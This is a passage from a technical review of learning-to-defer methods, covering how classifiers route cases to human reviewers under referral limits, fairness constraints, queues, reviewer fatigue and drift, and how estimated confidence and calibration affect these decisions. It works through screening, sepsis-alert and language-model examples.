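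The problem is much harder when the rule cannot split tied cases. Suppose there are three kinds of case, and the rule must treat all cases of one kind alike. The first kind makes up 6% of cases and has a loss difference of 0.22. The other two make up 5% each and have a loss difference of 0.20. With a limit of 10%, a system that starts with the largest loss difference refers the first kind and has no room for another. It prevents 13.2 errors per 1,000 cases, while referring the other two kinds would prevent 20. Choosing which kinds to refer is the knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable items. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best deterministic rule under a referral limit is at least as hard as this problem, so nobody knows a fast method for every instance. If the system may split a kind, it refers all of the first and four fifths of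 the second, which prevents 21.2 errors per 1,000 cases, more than any rule that keeps the kinds whole.

Charusaie and Samadi prove that, for n past cases with no two inputs alike, a deterministic rule that ranks the cases by their observed loss difference is at most 1/n worse than the best random rule.

### Human effort as a quantity to allocate

A referral limit assumes that every referred case takes one reading. Raghu and colleagues start from a total budget of human effort, which can be measured in minutes or in the number of doctors who look at an image. A planner decides which cases the algorithm handles alone and how many units of effort each of the others receives. Let g(x) be the algorithm's loss on a case and f(x, k) the human loss after k units of effort. The planner minimises the sum of g over the automated cases and f over the rest without exceeding the budget.

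The price argument still works if τ is the price of a unit of effort instead of a place. Each case is assigned the effort k that minimises f(x, k) + τk, or left to the algorithm if g(x) is below that minimum. In the screening example, suppose that several radiologists can read the same image independently and the majority decides. Three readings raise the accuracy on group D from 95% to 99.3%, so the second and third prevent an average of about 0.02 errors each. A first reading in group B prevents 0.08, so group B should come before any repeat readings in group D. In group C, three readings raise the accuracy from 62% to 67.7%. They prevent about 0.026 errors per reading, while a single reading prevents 0.02, so if blurred images are worth reading at all, they are worth at least three readings. Repeat readings would help less if the same images confused every radiologist.

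Raghu and colleagues use a simpler scheme in practice. The algorithm handles a share α of the images, and the doctors divide their whole budget evenly over the rest. If the budget is one reading per image and α is 60%, each remaining image gets 2.5 readings on average. The *triage score* of an image is the human's expected error minus the algorithm's, which is the loss difference with the opposite sign. The images with the highest scores go to the algorithm. The score depends on α, because a larger α gives each remaining image more readings, which lowers the human's error.

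They also let a planner give the algorithm's errors a weight λ, for example because nobody would notice them in time to correct them. The loss difference becomes λ times the algorithm's error probability, minus the human's error probability. In the screening example, this weight changes which images the radiologist should read first.

| Weight λ on the classifier's errors | Order in which groups go to the radiologist |
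|---|---|
| 1 | D, B, C |
| 2 | D, C, B, A |
| 3 | C, D, B, A |

Above λ = 2.2, the referral order matches the order of increasing confidence, because the classifier's error probability outweighs differences in the radiologist's accuracy across groups. A hospital that counts one machine error as three human errors could therefore rank this batch by confidence without any loss.

In their experiment on retina photographs, doctors graded each image from 1 to 5, and a patient with grade 3 or higher needs to see a specialist. A neural network was trained on individual doctors' grades, and its cutoff was set so that it referred as many patients as the majority of the doctors did. It was evaluated on a small separate set of images. Each of these had independent grades from many doctors, plus a grade that several doctors had agreed on after discussion, which was treated as correct.

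The network's stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the researchers estimated its error on each image by simulation. They drew one doctor's grade for every image and counted how many grades called for a specialist. They then let the network select that many patients, starting from its highest scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the share of wrong answers on each image as the network's estimated error probability. The doctors had a lower error probability than the network on only about 5% of the images.

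Two small networks then predicted how likely the algorithm and the doctors were to err on each image, and the difference between the two predictions was the triage score. The researchers varied α, and the best split had an error of about 3.5%, against 5.5% for the doctors and 4% for the algorithm. Ranking images by the algorithm's uncertainty alone, which for two labels is the same as ranking by confidence, also beat both, but by a smaller margin.

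The reduction to 3.5% has two causes, and the figure does not separate them. The doctors received images on which they were relatively good, and each of those images received more readings than before. The extra readings could reduce the error even if the images were poorly chosen. The researchers also tuned α on the same images they used to measure the error, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

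The predictor of the doctors' errors also had a weakness, because it learned from cases in which doctors disagreed with one another. It therefore rates an image as easy if the image misleads all of them in the same way. Ranking images by the true difference in error probability did much better than ranking them by the predicted difference, but it used each image's agreed grade, which is not available when the patient arrives. The gap between the two rankings is therefore an upper limit on what better predictors could gain.

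If the algorithm's errors would do serious harm, it should keep only cases on which it is almost never wrong. Averaged over three training runs, ranking by uncertainty gave a set of 35% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, and using the two predictors gave one of 44%. These error-free sets were smaller on a second group of images with noisier labels. In one of the three runs on that group, the predictors placed two images that the algorithm got wrong among the safest, which reduced the error-free share from 24% to 10%. An error-free set in a small evaluation does not guarantee an error-free set among new patients.

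All the doctors' grades came from records. No doctor graded a set of images from which an algorithm had already removed the easy ones, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors would grade such a set as accurately or as fast. It also counts every grade as the same amount of work, although hard images may take longer.

The randomised MASAI trial in Sweden later tested an allocation of readings with working radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, AI software sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 with the usual two readings, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*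 reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 among all 105,915 women, and a 44.2% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, cancers that appeared between two screening rounds were 12% less frequent with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software also assisted the radiologists while they read, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the allocation. At least one radiologist read every mammogram.

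### Several limits at once

Besides limiting human time, a hospital or a court may want to limit the share of sick people the system misses, or the difference in how it treats two groups. Charusaie and Samadi show that each limit gets its own weight. The system can choose any label or refer the case, and each of these actions starts with a score equal to its probability of being right. For each limit, the system subtracts the limit's weight times how much the action counts toward that limit. It then takes the action with the highest score. Ties may again require a random choice.

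When the only constraint is a limit on referrals, the scores are P(0 | x), P(1 | x) and h(x) − t. The system refers when h(x) − t exceeds the confidence. This rule is the same as the threshold on the loss difference.

Limiting the share of sick women whom the classifier and the radiologist together miss has the same effect as raising M, the loss for a missed disease. If the limit has Lagrange multiplier k, the loss for each miss is 1 + k/P(1), where P(1) is the share of sick women among all women. In the screening example, P(1) is about 0.35, so k = 3.15 has the same effect as M = 10.

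Their proof generalises a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Neyman and Pearson showed that the statistical test that detects the most real effects at a given rate of false alarms compares the ratio of the data's likelihoods under the two hypotheses with a threshold. In both problems the best rule selects the cases that give the most benefit per unit of the limited quantity. The generalisation holds if the system could still meet the limits after they changed slightly. If the calculated Lagrange multiplier for a limit is negative, that limit does not bind.

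One of their examples is demographic parity, which requires the system to give positive decisions to roughly equal shares of two groups of people. Suppose a bank approves loans, groups 0 and 1 have equal numbers of applicants, and group 1 would get more approvals without the limit. A penalty of k per unit of difference between the groups' approval rates then subtracts 2k from the score of an approval in group 1 and adds 2k in group 0. The factor is 2 because each group is half of all applicants. A referral counts toward the difference only if the human approves, so its score changes by 2k times the probability that she does.

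Suppose k is 0.1 and two applicants, one from each group, would each repay with probability 0.70. A loan officer would judge either of them correctly with probability 0.75 and approve either with probability 0.50.

| Applicant | Approve | Decline | Refer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, no limit on the difference | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | refer |
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.65 | refer |
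| Group 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | approve |

The applicant from group 0 gets the loan at once, while the otherwise identical applicant from group 1 goes to the loan officer. If the officer's time is also limited, the score of a referral falls by t, and the applicant from group 1 still goes to the officer as long as t is below 0.15. No other rule meets this definition of parity with fewer errors, though this doesn't settle whether the unequal treatment is fair.

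A fairness constraint must apply to the whole system, because a fair classifier and a fair human can form an unfair team. Charusaie and Samadi construct a case with four equally common types of applicant, all of whom deserve approval. Types 1 and 2 belong to one group, and types 3 and 4 to the other. The classifier approves types 1 and 3, and the human approves types 2 and 3, so each approves half of each group. The most accurate division of work leaves type 1 to the classifier and refers type 2 to the human. Type 3 is approved and type 4 rejected whoever decides, so the team approves everyone in the first group and half of the second.

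The same scheme works for several experts with separate workload limits. Each expert is assigned a penalty, and each case goes to the decision-maker whose probability of being right, minus any penalty, is highest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* cites work by Alves and colleagues (2024) on limits of this kind.

The multiplier for each limit has to be estimated from data. With a single limit the search is easy, because the system uses less of the limit as the multiplier rises. With several limits, Charusaie and Samadi's algorithm tries many combinations of multipliers, which takes longer with each added limit.

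Their method estimates the probabilities first and then applies the prices. An alternative is to label each past case by whether it should have gone to the human and train a network on these labels. The last step of Okati and colleagues' algorithm does this for the referral limit. Charusaie and Samadi object that the labels discard information that the best rule needs. Suppose a past case is labelled "refer" only if the human was right and the classifier wrong. In two hospitals, the classifier is right on two thirds of the cases. The human is right on every case in the first hospital, but in the second only on the third that the classifier gets wrong. Both hospitals label a third of their cases "refer", so a network trained on the labels alone cannot tell the hospitals apart. Yet if x does not help to predict who will be right, every case should go to the human in the first hospital and none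 in the second, where referring every case would raise the error rate from one third to two thirds.

They tested their method on the records of 7,214 criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend within two years. For 1,000 of the defendants, people had made the same prediction from a short description. The method achieved smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods did, but it was not always more accurate than they were when a larger difference was acceptable. A second test used 1.6 million rows of American survey data on income and a simulated human who was right on 85% of white people and 60% of others. The researchers limited the difference in error rates between the two groups, and the limit held on new data. Accuracy rose as they loosened the limit.

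## Referral costs that change with workload and time

The rules so far compare each case with one number for the whole batch, either the referral cost or the value of a referral place when places are limited. This works if the human reads the last case as quickly and as well as the first. When cases arrive one by one and share the same reviewers, each referral lengthens the queue for later cases and may tire the radiologist. The cost of a referral then depends on how many came before it and includes the harm to later cases.

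### A queue in front of the human

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes a language model that either answers a question itself or refers it to experts. At most one question arrives per round. The state consists of the number of questions already waiting for the experts and the model's confidence level on the new question. In the experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts are always right and finish one question per round with probability 0.35, and at most eight questions can wait.

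Suppose a question arrives every round. The model is always right on the 70% of questions that are easy and right on 40% of the hard ones, and its confidence level separates the two groups. Its answer to a hard question has an expected loss of 0.6, so a rule with a constant referral cost refers all the hard questions if that cost is below 0.6 and none otherwise.

Neither choice is good. The experts can review 35% of the questions and only 30% are hard, so they have enough capacity for every hard question. But hard questions sometimes come in runs, and if all of them were referred with no limit on the queue, an average of 3.9 questions would be waiting. The average referral would wait 13 rounds, which costs 0.39, more than the review itself. Referring a fixed share of the hard questions at random, ideally about 70%, is better. Deciding whether to refer each question based on the current length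 of the queue is better still.

| Rule | Expected cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| refer every hard question | 192 |
| refer none | 180 |
| refer a random 70% of the hard questions | 136 |
| refer a hard question only if at most one question is waiting | 118 |

The optimal rule follows from comparing the two actions. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is right and b the number of questions waiting. If the system returns the answer, the expected cost is 1 − q plus the future cost of a system with b questions waiting. If it refers the question, the cost is the review plus the future cost of a system with one more question waiting. The difference between the two futures does not depend on q, because the queue evolves in the same way whatever the question was. The *marginal cost* of a referral in round t is therefore

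M_t(b) = review cost + (expected future cost after referring − expected future cost after not referring),

and the system should refer when 1 − q > M_t(b), which is the same as q < 1 − M_t(b). This is Chow's rule with M_t(b) in place of c. If the experts could make mistakes, the loss difference would replace 1 − q, and the rest of the argument would not change.

The marginal cost never falls as the queue grows, regardless of the model's accuracies, so each confidence level has a queue length at which referral stops.

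The last round is the easiest to calculate because referrals made then can't delay later questions. The experts still have to clear the queue, and each round of waiting still adds 0.03 to the referral cost. A question that joins b others in the queue waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average.

| Questions waiting | Average wait of a new referral, in rounds | Marginal cost | Refer if the model's accuracy is below |
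|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

When the queue is empty, the system refers a question even if the model has a two-in-three chance of answering it correctly. When seven questions are waiting, it returns an answer that is probably wrong, because a review would add more expected loss through delay than it would remove by preventing errors.

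In the round before the last, a referral can also delay the next question. If the queue is empty, the referred question is still waiting in the next round with probability 0.65, and the new question is hard with probability 0.3. The system would refer that hard question too, and the question would wait about 2.9 rounds longer, at a cost of 0.086. The expected cost of this delay is 0.65 × 0.3 × 0.086 ≈ 0.017, which raises the marginal cost from 0.306 to 0.322. Such effects add up when many rounds remain. In the last round the system should refer a hard question when up to three others are waiting, but far from the end it should do so only when at most one is. The highest threshold the optimal rule ever uses is 0.69, for an empty queue in the last round.

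The experiments used school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exam questions. Small language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence level. The system had to learn from the experts' reviews how accurate the model was at each level. Ignoring the queue did not raise costs when the experts finished every review before the next question arrived. When the experts were slower, rules that took the queue into account generally had much lower costs.

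Other queueing models lead to the same kind of rule. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) proves that the risk needed to justify a human review never falls as the queue grows, and calls the effect "congestion shedding". When it is busy, the system decides some cases that it would otherwise send for review, so its error rate rises with the workload even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) studies which patients to admit to a queue. A patient should join if the benefit exceeds a cut-off that depends on the number waiting, and the benefit may also depend on that number.

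Sometimes waiting does no harm, but each reviewer must receive a fixed share of the cases in the long run. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, keep a running count for each human and each model. For a radiologist with a target share of 20%, the count rises by 0.8 with every case she receives and falls by 0.2 with every case that goes elsewhere, but never below zero. The system multiplies each count by a small constant, subtracts the result from that reviewer's estimated accuracy, and gives the case to the reviewer with the highest result. This penalty is a moving estimate of how much accuracy a place in the reviewer's share is worth, so nobody has to calculate that value in advance. A smaller constant loses less accuracy in the long run but allows larger temporary departures from the target shares.

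### A human who tires

A referral can also tire the human and make her less accurate on later cases. Suppose two cases remain, and the classifier's confidence is 0.90 on the first and 0.60 on the second. The human is right with probability 0.95 now, but with probability 0.80 after handling one more case. A policy that refers each case when the human is more likely to be right than the classifier refers both, and the expected number of right answers is 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75. If the classifier decides the first case and the human decides only the second, the expected number is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85.

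The rule therefore needs a charge for fatigue. Let w(n) be the human's accuracy after n cases, and let W(n) be the expected number of right answers on all later cases if she has handled n so far. The system should refer when

w(n) − q(x) > W(n) − W(n + 1).

The right-hand side is the number of later correct answers lost because one more case tires her. In the example it is 0.15, which is more than the 0.05 gained by referring the first case. For someone who is still warming up, it can be negative, and referring a case may then be worthwhile even when the classifier is slightly better on that case.

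Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a neural network to make this trade-off. The state consists of the current image and the number of cases the human has handled so far. The network learns by trial and error over whole sessions, and two multipliers keep the share of referrals between a lower and an upper limit.

The experiments use simulated humans, whose accuracy rises to a peak during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one 100-case session, accuracy starts at 90%, nears 100% after 5 cases, falls to 85% after about 38 and ends near 70%. Only referred cases cause fatigue, and the human recovers fully before the next session. The images come from four collections: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled by emotion. Each test session has 100 or 200 images.

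Zhang and colleagues compared their network with four methods that assume a constant human accuracy. They averaged the combined accuracy of machine and human over every share of decisions made by the machine, from none to all. Their network did best on all four collections, by 3.0 percentage points on the everyday objects (74.0% against 71.0%) and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others. In further tests on the everyday objects, they varied how fast the human tired and trained every method on the same fatigue pattern used in its test.

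| Human's accuracy during the session | Best of the four other methods | Zhang and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays above 80% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 0.8 |
| peaks, then declines gradually | 73.1% | 76.9% | 3.8 |
| falls from above 90% to below 50% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 5.0 |

Most of the advantage disappears when the human hardly tires, as the rule predicts, because W(n) − W(n + 1) is then close to zero. Giving one of the ordinary methods a memory of the session without changing its training improved accuracy when the machine decided most cases but reduced it when the human did.

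They also took a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and applied it to the colon images. Their network again did best. But no radiologist took part, and the simulated human was equally likely to err on easy and hard images. Every referral also tired it by the same amount. A rule that refers only hard cases could well tire a real person faster than the curve assumes.

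### Human accuracy that drifts

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the human's accuracy depends on the time and not on the number of referrals. A radiologist may read less well in the late morning and better after lunch, whatever the system sends her. A referral now does not change her accuracy later, so the system can decide each case separately again. If h_t(x) is the human's accuracy on x at time t, and a review has no cost of its own, the rule is to refer when

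h_t(x) ≥ q(x).

Time affects whether to refer a case x only if the human's accuracy h_t(x) is above the classifier's confidence at some times and below it at others. For example, a human whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% should still receive every case on which the classifier's confidence is 70%.

There is some evidence that drift of this size occurs. In one study, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. But among 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small photographs, only 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first.

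The main experiment used the accuracy curves of three of those 18 workers. The researchers simulated experts who followed these curves over sequences of 50 images. They compared a system that ignores time with one that uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one image to the next. The network also received feedback on whether the expert had been right on earlier referrals, except in a separate test.

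| Worker's accuracy during the session | System ignores time | Recurrent network with feedback | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| near perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| a short lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| near perfect, then a milder decline | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Feedback added little because the expert followed the same curve in training and testing, so the network could get most of what it needed from the position in the sequence. Feedback helped more, by up to about 0.6 points, when the researchers added an unexpected drop in accuracy. When they replayed the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with 200 answers per worker the last could be due to chance. The worker with the largest gain had passed only 6 of 10 attention checks, so that curve may reflect a loss of effort more than fatigue.

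A second experiment on chest X-rays took the pattern of drift from 117,402 reports written by trainee radiologists, whose first drafts needed more correction as the day went on. Adapting to the time raised a measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, from 0.792 to about 0.837. With a second pattern, from an emergency department, the measure rose from 0.774 to about 0.807. The researchers had to exaggerate the drift to get these results, and they call the exaggerated version a stress test. When they scaled the drift to the range of accuracies measured for real radiologists on such images, about 70% to 89%, it was too small to change the referral decisions over the week, so a rule that ignored the time of day would have been good enough.

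The third test, on offensive tweets, used invented accuracy curves, and the recurrent network gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

A system that adapts in this way learns whether the human is right only from the cases it refers. If it stops referring because her accuracy has fallen, it cannot find out that she has recovered, and so may not start again. An occasional referral that looks unnecessary on the current estimate can therefore be worth its cost for the information it provides.

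### Limited staff and alerts that people may ignore

In many hospitals the algorithm can refer a case only by sending an alert, which patients or staff may ignore. Other people ask for the service without an alert. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, work out how many people such a system should flag when staff time is limited.

In one example, 100 people have probabilities of needing the service that are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. A person asks for the service with probability 0.6 if flagged and 0.1 if not. The staff can serve 20 people and choose at random among those who ask.

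| People flagged | Expected requests | People served | Average need among those who ask | Served people who need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 0.65 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |
| 30 | 25 | 20 | 0.71 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 20 | 0.70 | 14.0 |

Flagging 20 people exactly fills the places, but flagging 30 is slightly better. Eight of the 20 requests in the second row come from unflagged people, whose average need is only 0.4. Flagging more people gives some of those places to people with greater need. Once the places are full, an extra request displaces one of average need, so another alert helps only if that person's need is above the average among all requests. This holds up to about the 29th person, whose need is 0.71, equal to the average.

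The best alert threshold is the lower of two thresholds, one that just fills the capacity and one that maximises the average need among those who ask. The system should therefore always flag at least enough people to fill the capacity, and more when places are scarce. With 40 places, it should flag 60 people, which is just enough to fill them. With 10 places, unflagged people alone would fill them, so a system designed only to fill capacity would send no alerts and serve 5 people who need the service. Flagging 29 people would raise that to 7.1.

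If nobody makes a request without an alert, there are no low-need requests to displace. The average need is then highest when the system flags only the very few people at highest risk. The threshold that just fills the capacity is therefore the lower of the two thresholds, and the system should use it. The result also depends on how the staff choose whom to serve. If they always serve the people with the highest scores first, surplus requests do no harm, and flagging everyone can be best. In simulations where the staff followed the scores only part of the time, the threshold derived for random choice stayed close to the best one.

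Chan and colleagues tested the rule on records of 85,160 hospital stays, in a simulation of alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated shift had 200 patients and one physician assistant with time to check between 10 and 100 of them. Based on a clinician's estimates, a patient had a 0.6 chance of being put forward for a check with an alert and a 0.1 chance without one. Flagging a fixed 20% or 40% of patients, regardless of capacity, caught up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best threshold. The threshold that just fills capacity did well when the assistant had plenty of time but worse when she had little.

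The choice of algorithm also depended on capacity. One model had the larger area under its ROC curve, 0.826 against 0.806, but the other model caught up to 22.8% more cases when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients. With so few checks, the system uses only the top of each model's ranking, whereas the area gives equal weight to the whole ranking.

### Decisions that constrain one another

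Sometimes decisions conflict. When a hospital matches patients to appointment times, giving one patient a slot takes it from another, so ranking patients by loss difference cannot settle who should decide each one. The method in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz et al., 2025) chooses the machine's matches jointly and leaves the remaining patients and slots to a person. In a study with 800 participants, this division produced better matches than either the people or the algorithm alone.

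## Thresholds on estimated probabilities

The rules so far use the true confidence and the human's true accuracy, but a working system has only estimates of them. The usual approach, called a *plug-in rule*, puts the estimates into the optimal rule as if they were exact. How much the estimation errors worsen decisions depends on how the operator sets the threshold.

### Calibration for a stated cost, ordering for a limit

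A stated referral cost c fixes the confidence threshold at 1 − c in advance, so each estimate has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. Under a referral limit, only the order of the estimates matters, so a proper uncertainty score, as Franc and colleagues define it, is enough.

Suppose the classifier for the 1,000 screening images is overconfident and squares the odds that its answer is right. If the true probability is 0.75, the odds are 3 to 1, so the classifier reports odds of 9 to 1, or a confidence of 0.90.

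| Group | True confidence | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, and only group C falls below it. Group D stays with the classifier, which raises the total cost from 103 to 110.5. With a limit of 350 referrals, the system refers C and D, as it would with the true probabilities, because the distortion has not changed the order. The operator with a stated cost can also recover the right decisions by moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.94, the classifier's output when the true confidence is 0.8. She needs labelled cases to find that number, whereas setting a limit requires only a batch of unlabelled images. If she sets a 30% limit using 1,000 past images, the share referred later will typically differ from 30% by about 1.4 percentage points.

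Calibrated estimates can also fail to rank cases correctly. Histogram binning, a common way to calibrate a classifier, puts cases with similar reported confidence in the same bin and gives them all the bin's share of right answers. If one bin covers confidences from 0.5 to 0.8, groups C and D both get 0.66, which is calibrated. At c = 0.2 the rule still refers both groups, so binning adds no cost. But with a limit of 200 places, the system has to pick 200 of these 350 images at random, which removes about 67 of the classifier's errors instead of 80. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against binning for this reason. Coarse bins can also do harm when the referral cost is stated. At c = 0.3 the rule would refer group D along with C, at an extra cost of 7.5.

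When the number of referrals is limited, an increasing distortion of confidence is harmless only if the system ranks cases by confidence alone. When the radiologist's accuracy varies, the system ranks images by the loss difference, and distorting one of its two terms can reorder them. With the overconfident classifier above, the estimated loss difference is positive only for group D, where it is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Given 600 places, the system would use only 150 and leave 120.5 errors instead of 96.5.

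### Why recalibration seldom improves the order

Recalibration fits a curve from reported confidence to the observed share of correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if the curve always rises, the ranking of cases doesn't change, so the classifier keeps the same cases at any given referral rate. Such recalibration therefore helps an operator with a stated cost but not one with a limit on referrals.

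Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a partial exception. A neural network computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a constant T before the conversion, and a T above 1 lowers the confidence. With two labels the order of cases never changes, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, but with three labels the order can change. In an example by Rabanser and Papernot, one case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case ranks higher. The larger T raises the probability of labels that were far behind the top one, and the first case has two such labels while the second has one. Rabanser and Papernot expect swaps like this to be rare.

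Their experiments with three networks on CIFAR-100 support this. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but hardly changed the distance to an ideal ordering, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. Averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks reduced that distance most, because averaging can reorder cases. They also trained a small extra network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, this predictor increasingly outperformed a single network's confidence, rescaled or not, as training went on. It gained little over the five-network average. An operator can run the same test. If the predictor outperforms the confidence, that is evidence that the order can improve.

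Franc and colleagues use two methods to train a separate score on top of a finished classifier. One predicts the classifier's loss on each labelled case by least squares. With enough data and a flexible enough predictor, this score equals the conditional risk, so it can be used with either a stated cost or a limit. The other compares cases in pairs and adds the first case's loss whenever its score is no higher than the second's. Minimizing this sum gives wrong answers the highest scores. The resulting scores rank cases by conditional risk, but their scale is arbitrary, so an operator with a stated cost c would still have to translate c into a threshold.

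### How well current models order their errors

The AUROC, the area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence, is a common measure of how well confidence orders answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half (*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, 2026). A random order gives 0.5. The AUROC does not measure calibration, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists a single value for confidence before and after recalibration because the two are identical.

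Even the best possible ranking can have an AUROC below 1. For the screening images, no ranking based on x can do better than the true confidence, yet its AUROC is only about 0.80, because some answers in group A are wrong by chance and many in group C are right by chance. AUROC therefore depends on both the difficulty of the cases and the quality of the estimates, so it is safest to compare models that answer the same questions.

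*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) makes such a comparison for six models that give a probability for the option they choose. Each answered about 1,270 questions.

| Model | AUROC | Answers with a stated probability of at least 0.90 | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 877 | 1.7% |
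| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 979 | 2.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 1,042 | 7.4% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 832 | 3.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 1,017 | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 199 | 3.0% |

Mercury Decide and Clef order their answers equally well by this measure, but a hospital that set c = 0.1 and kept every answer with a stated probability above 0.90 would see more than twice the error rate with Mercury Decide as with Clef. Solar Decide is overconfident, since it errs on 10% of such answers and a calibrated model would err on fewer. Kev 4B orders its answers worst of the six models but has a low error rate above 0.90, because it rarely reports probabilities that high.

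Two older model families did less well in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), which ranked questions by the gap between the two highest answer probabilities. Qwen, a Chinese model family, got 43.9% of the English questions wrong overall but 9.8% of the fifth on which it was most confident. In Arabic, its error rates were 57.0% and 35.4%. Jais, a model family built for Arabic, improved only from 69.2% to 54.3% in Arabic and from 63.1% to 44.8% in English. The English and Arabic questions came from different tests, so language alone may not explain the difference in results. A hospital that referred 80% of the Arabic questions would still get more than a third of the remaining answers wrong with either model family.

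Models that reason at length pose a further problem, because they may settle on an answer before they give a probability for it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured how well the probability of the chosen option predicted correctness on one set of hard questions. The AUROC was about 0.52 after 95% of the reasoning, hardly better than chance, and 0.58 at the end. On two other question sets, the average probability of the top option already exceeded 0.99 at the 95% point. However, when the models could decline to answer, they declined more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, in all 16 combinations of model and question set. A rule that uses only the answer's probability may therefore miss information that the model has.

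### Errors that differ by class

Both kinds of threshold fail if the estimates are too high for one label and too low for another. Fumera and colleagues show this in an example with two classes whose measurements overlap. The classifier overestimates the probability of the first class in part of the overlap, so it keeps cases that it should refer. It underestimates the probability of the second class elsewhere, so it refers cases that it should keep. Raising the single threshold corrects the first mistake but worsens the second, and lowering it does the opposite.

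A classifier that moves between clinics can have this fault. Suppose the screening classifier was trained on women of whom 21% were sick, and is now used on the 1,000 images, 35% of which come from sick women. It reports about half the true odds of disease on every image, so it is overconfident when it answers "healthy" and underconfident when it answers "disease".

| Group | Answer | True confidence | Reported confidence |
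|---|---|---|---|
| C | healthy | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | disease | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| D | healthy | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| A | healthy | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Groups B and D have changed places in the order of confidence. At c = 0.2, a threshold of 0.8 refers only group C, for a total of 110.5. No other single threshold gives a lower total, because any that refers D also refers B. The loss is larger under a limit of 350 referrals, where the radiologist gets group C and 150 images from B, and the classifier makes 55.5 errors instead of 33 on the images it keeps.

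As a remedy, Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted label. In the example, the right thresholds are 0.89 for "healthy" and 0.67 for "disease", which both correspond to a true confidence of 0.8. The system then refers C and D and keeps A and B, and the total is 103 again. Unequal error costs also call for separate thresholds on confidence, but here both errors cost the same and the thresholds differ only because the estimates are wrong.

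Fumera and colleagues set the thresholds by a step-by-step search. It begins with thresholds so low that the classifier refers nothing. At each step it tries raising each threshold by various amounts, and makes the change that adds the most accuracy on the kept cases per additional referral. It stops when no change improves accuracy within the referral limit. The search can miss the best combination of thresholds.

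They tested it on aerial and satellite-type images of farmland near Feltwell in England. The data were 10,944 pixels, each with 15 optical and radar measurements, and the task was to classify each pixel as sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They used 5,124 of the pixels to train a small neural network and a classifier that labelled each pixel by the 21 most similar training pixels. On the other 5,820 pixels, they compared five thresholds with a single one at referral rates from 0 to 20%. For both classifiers, the five thresholds gave higher accuracy on the pixels that were not referred.

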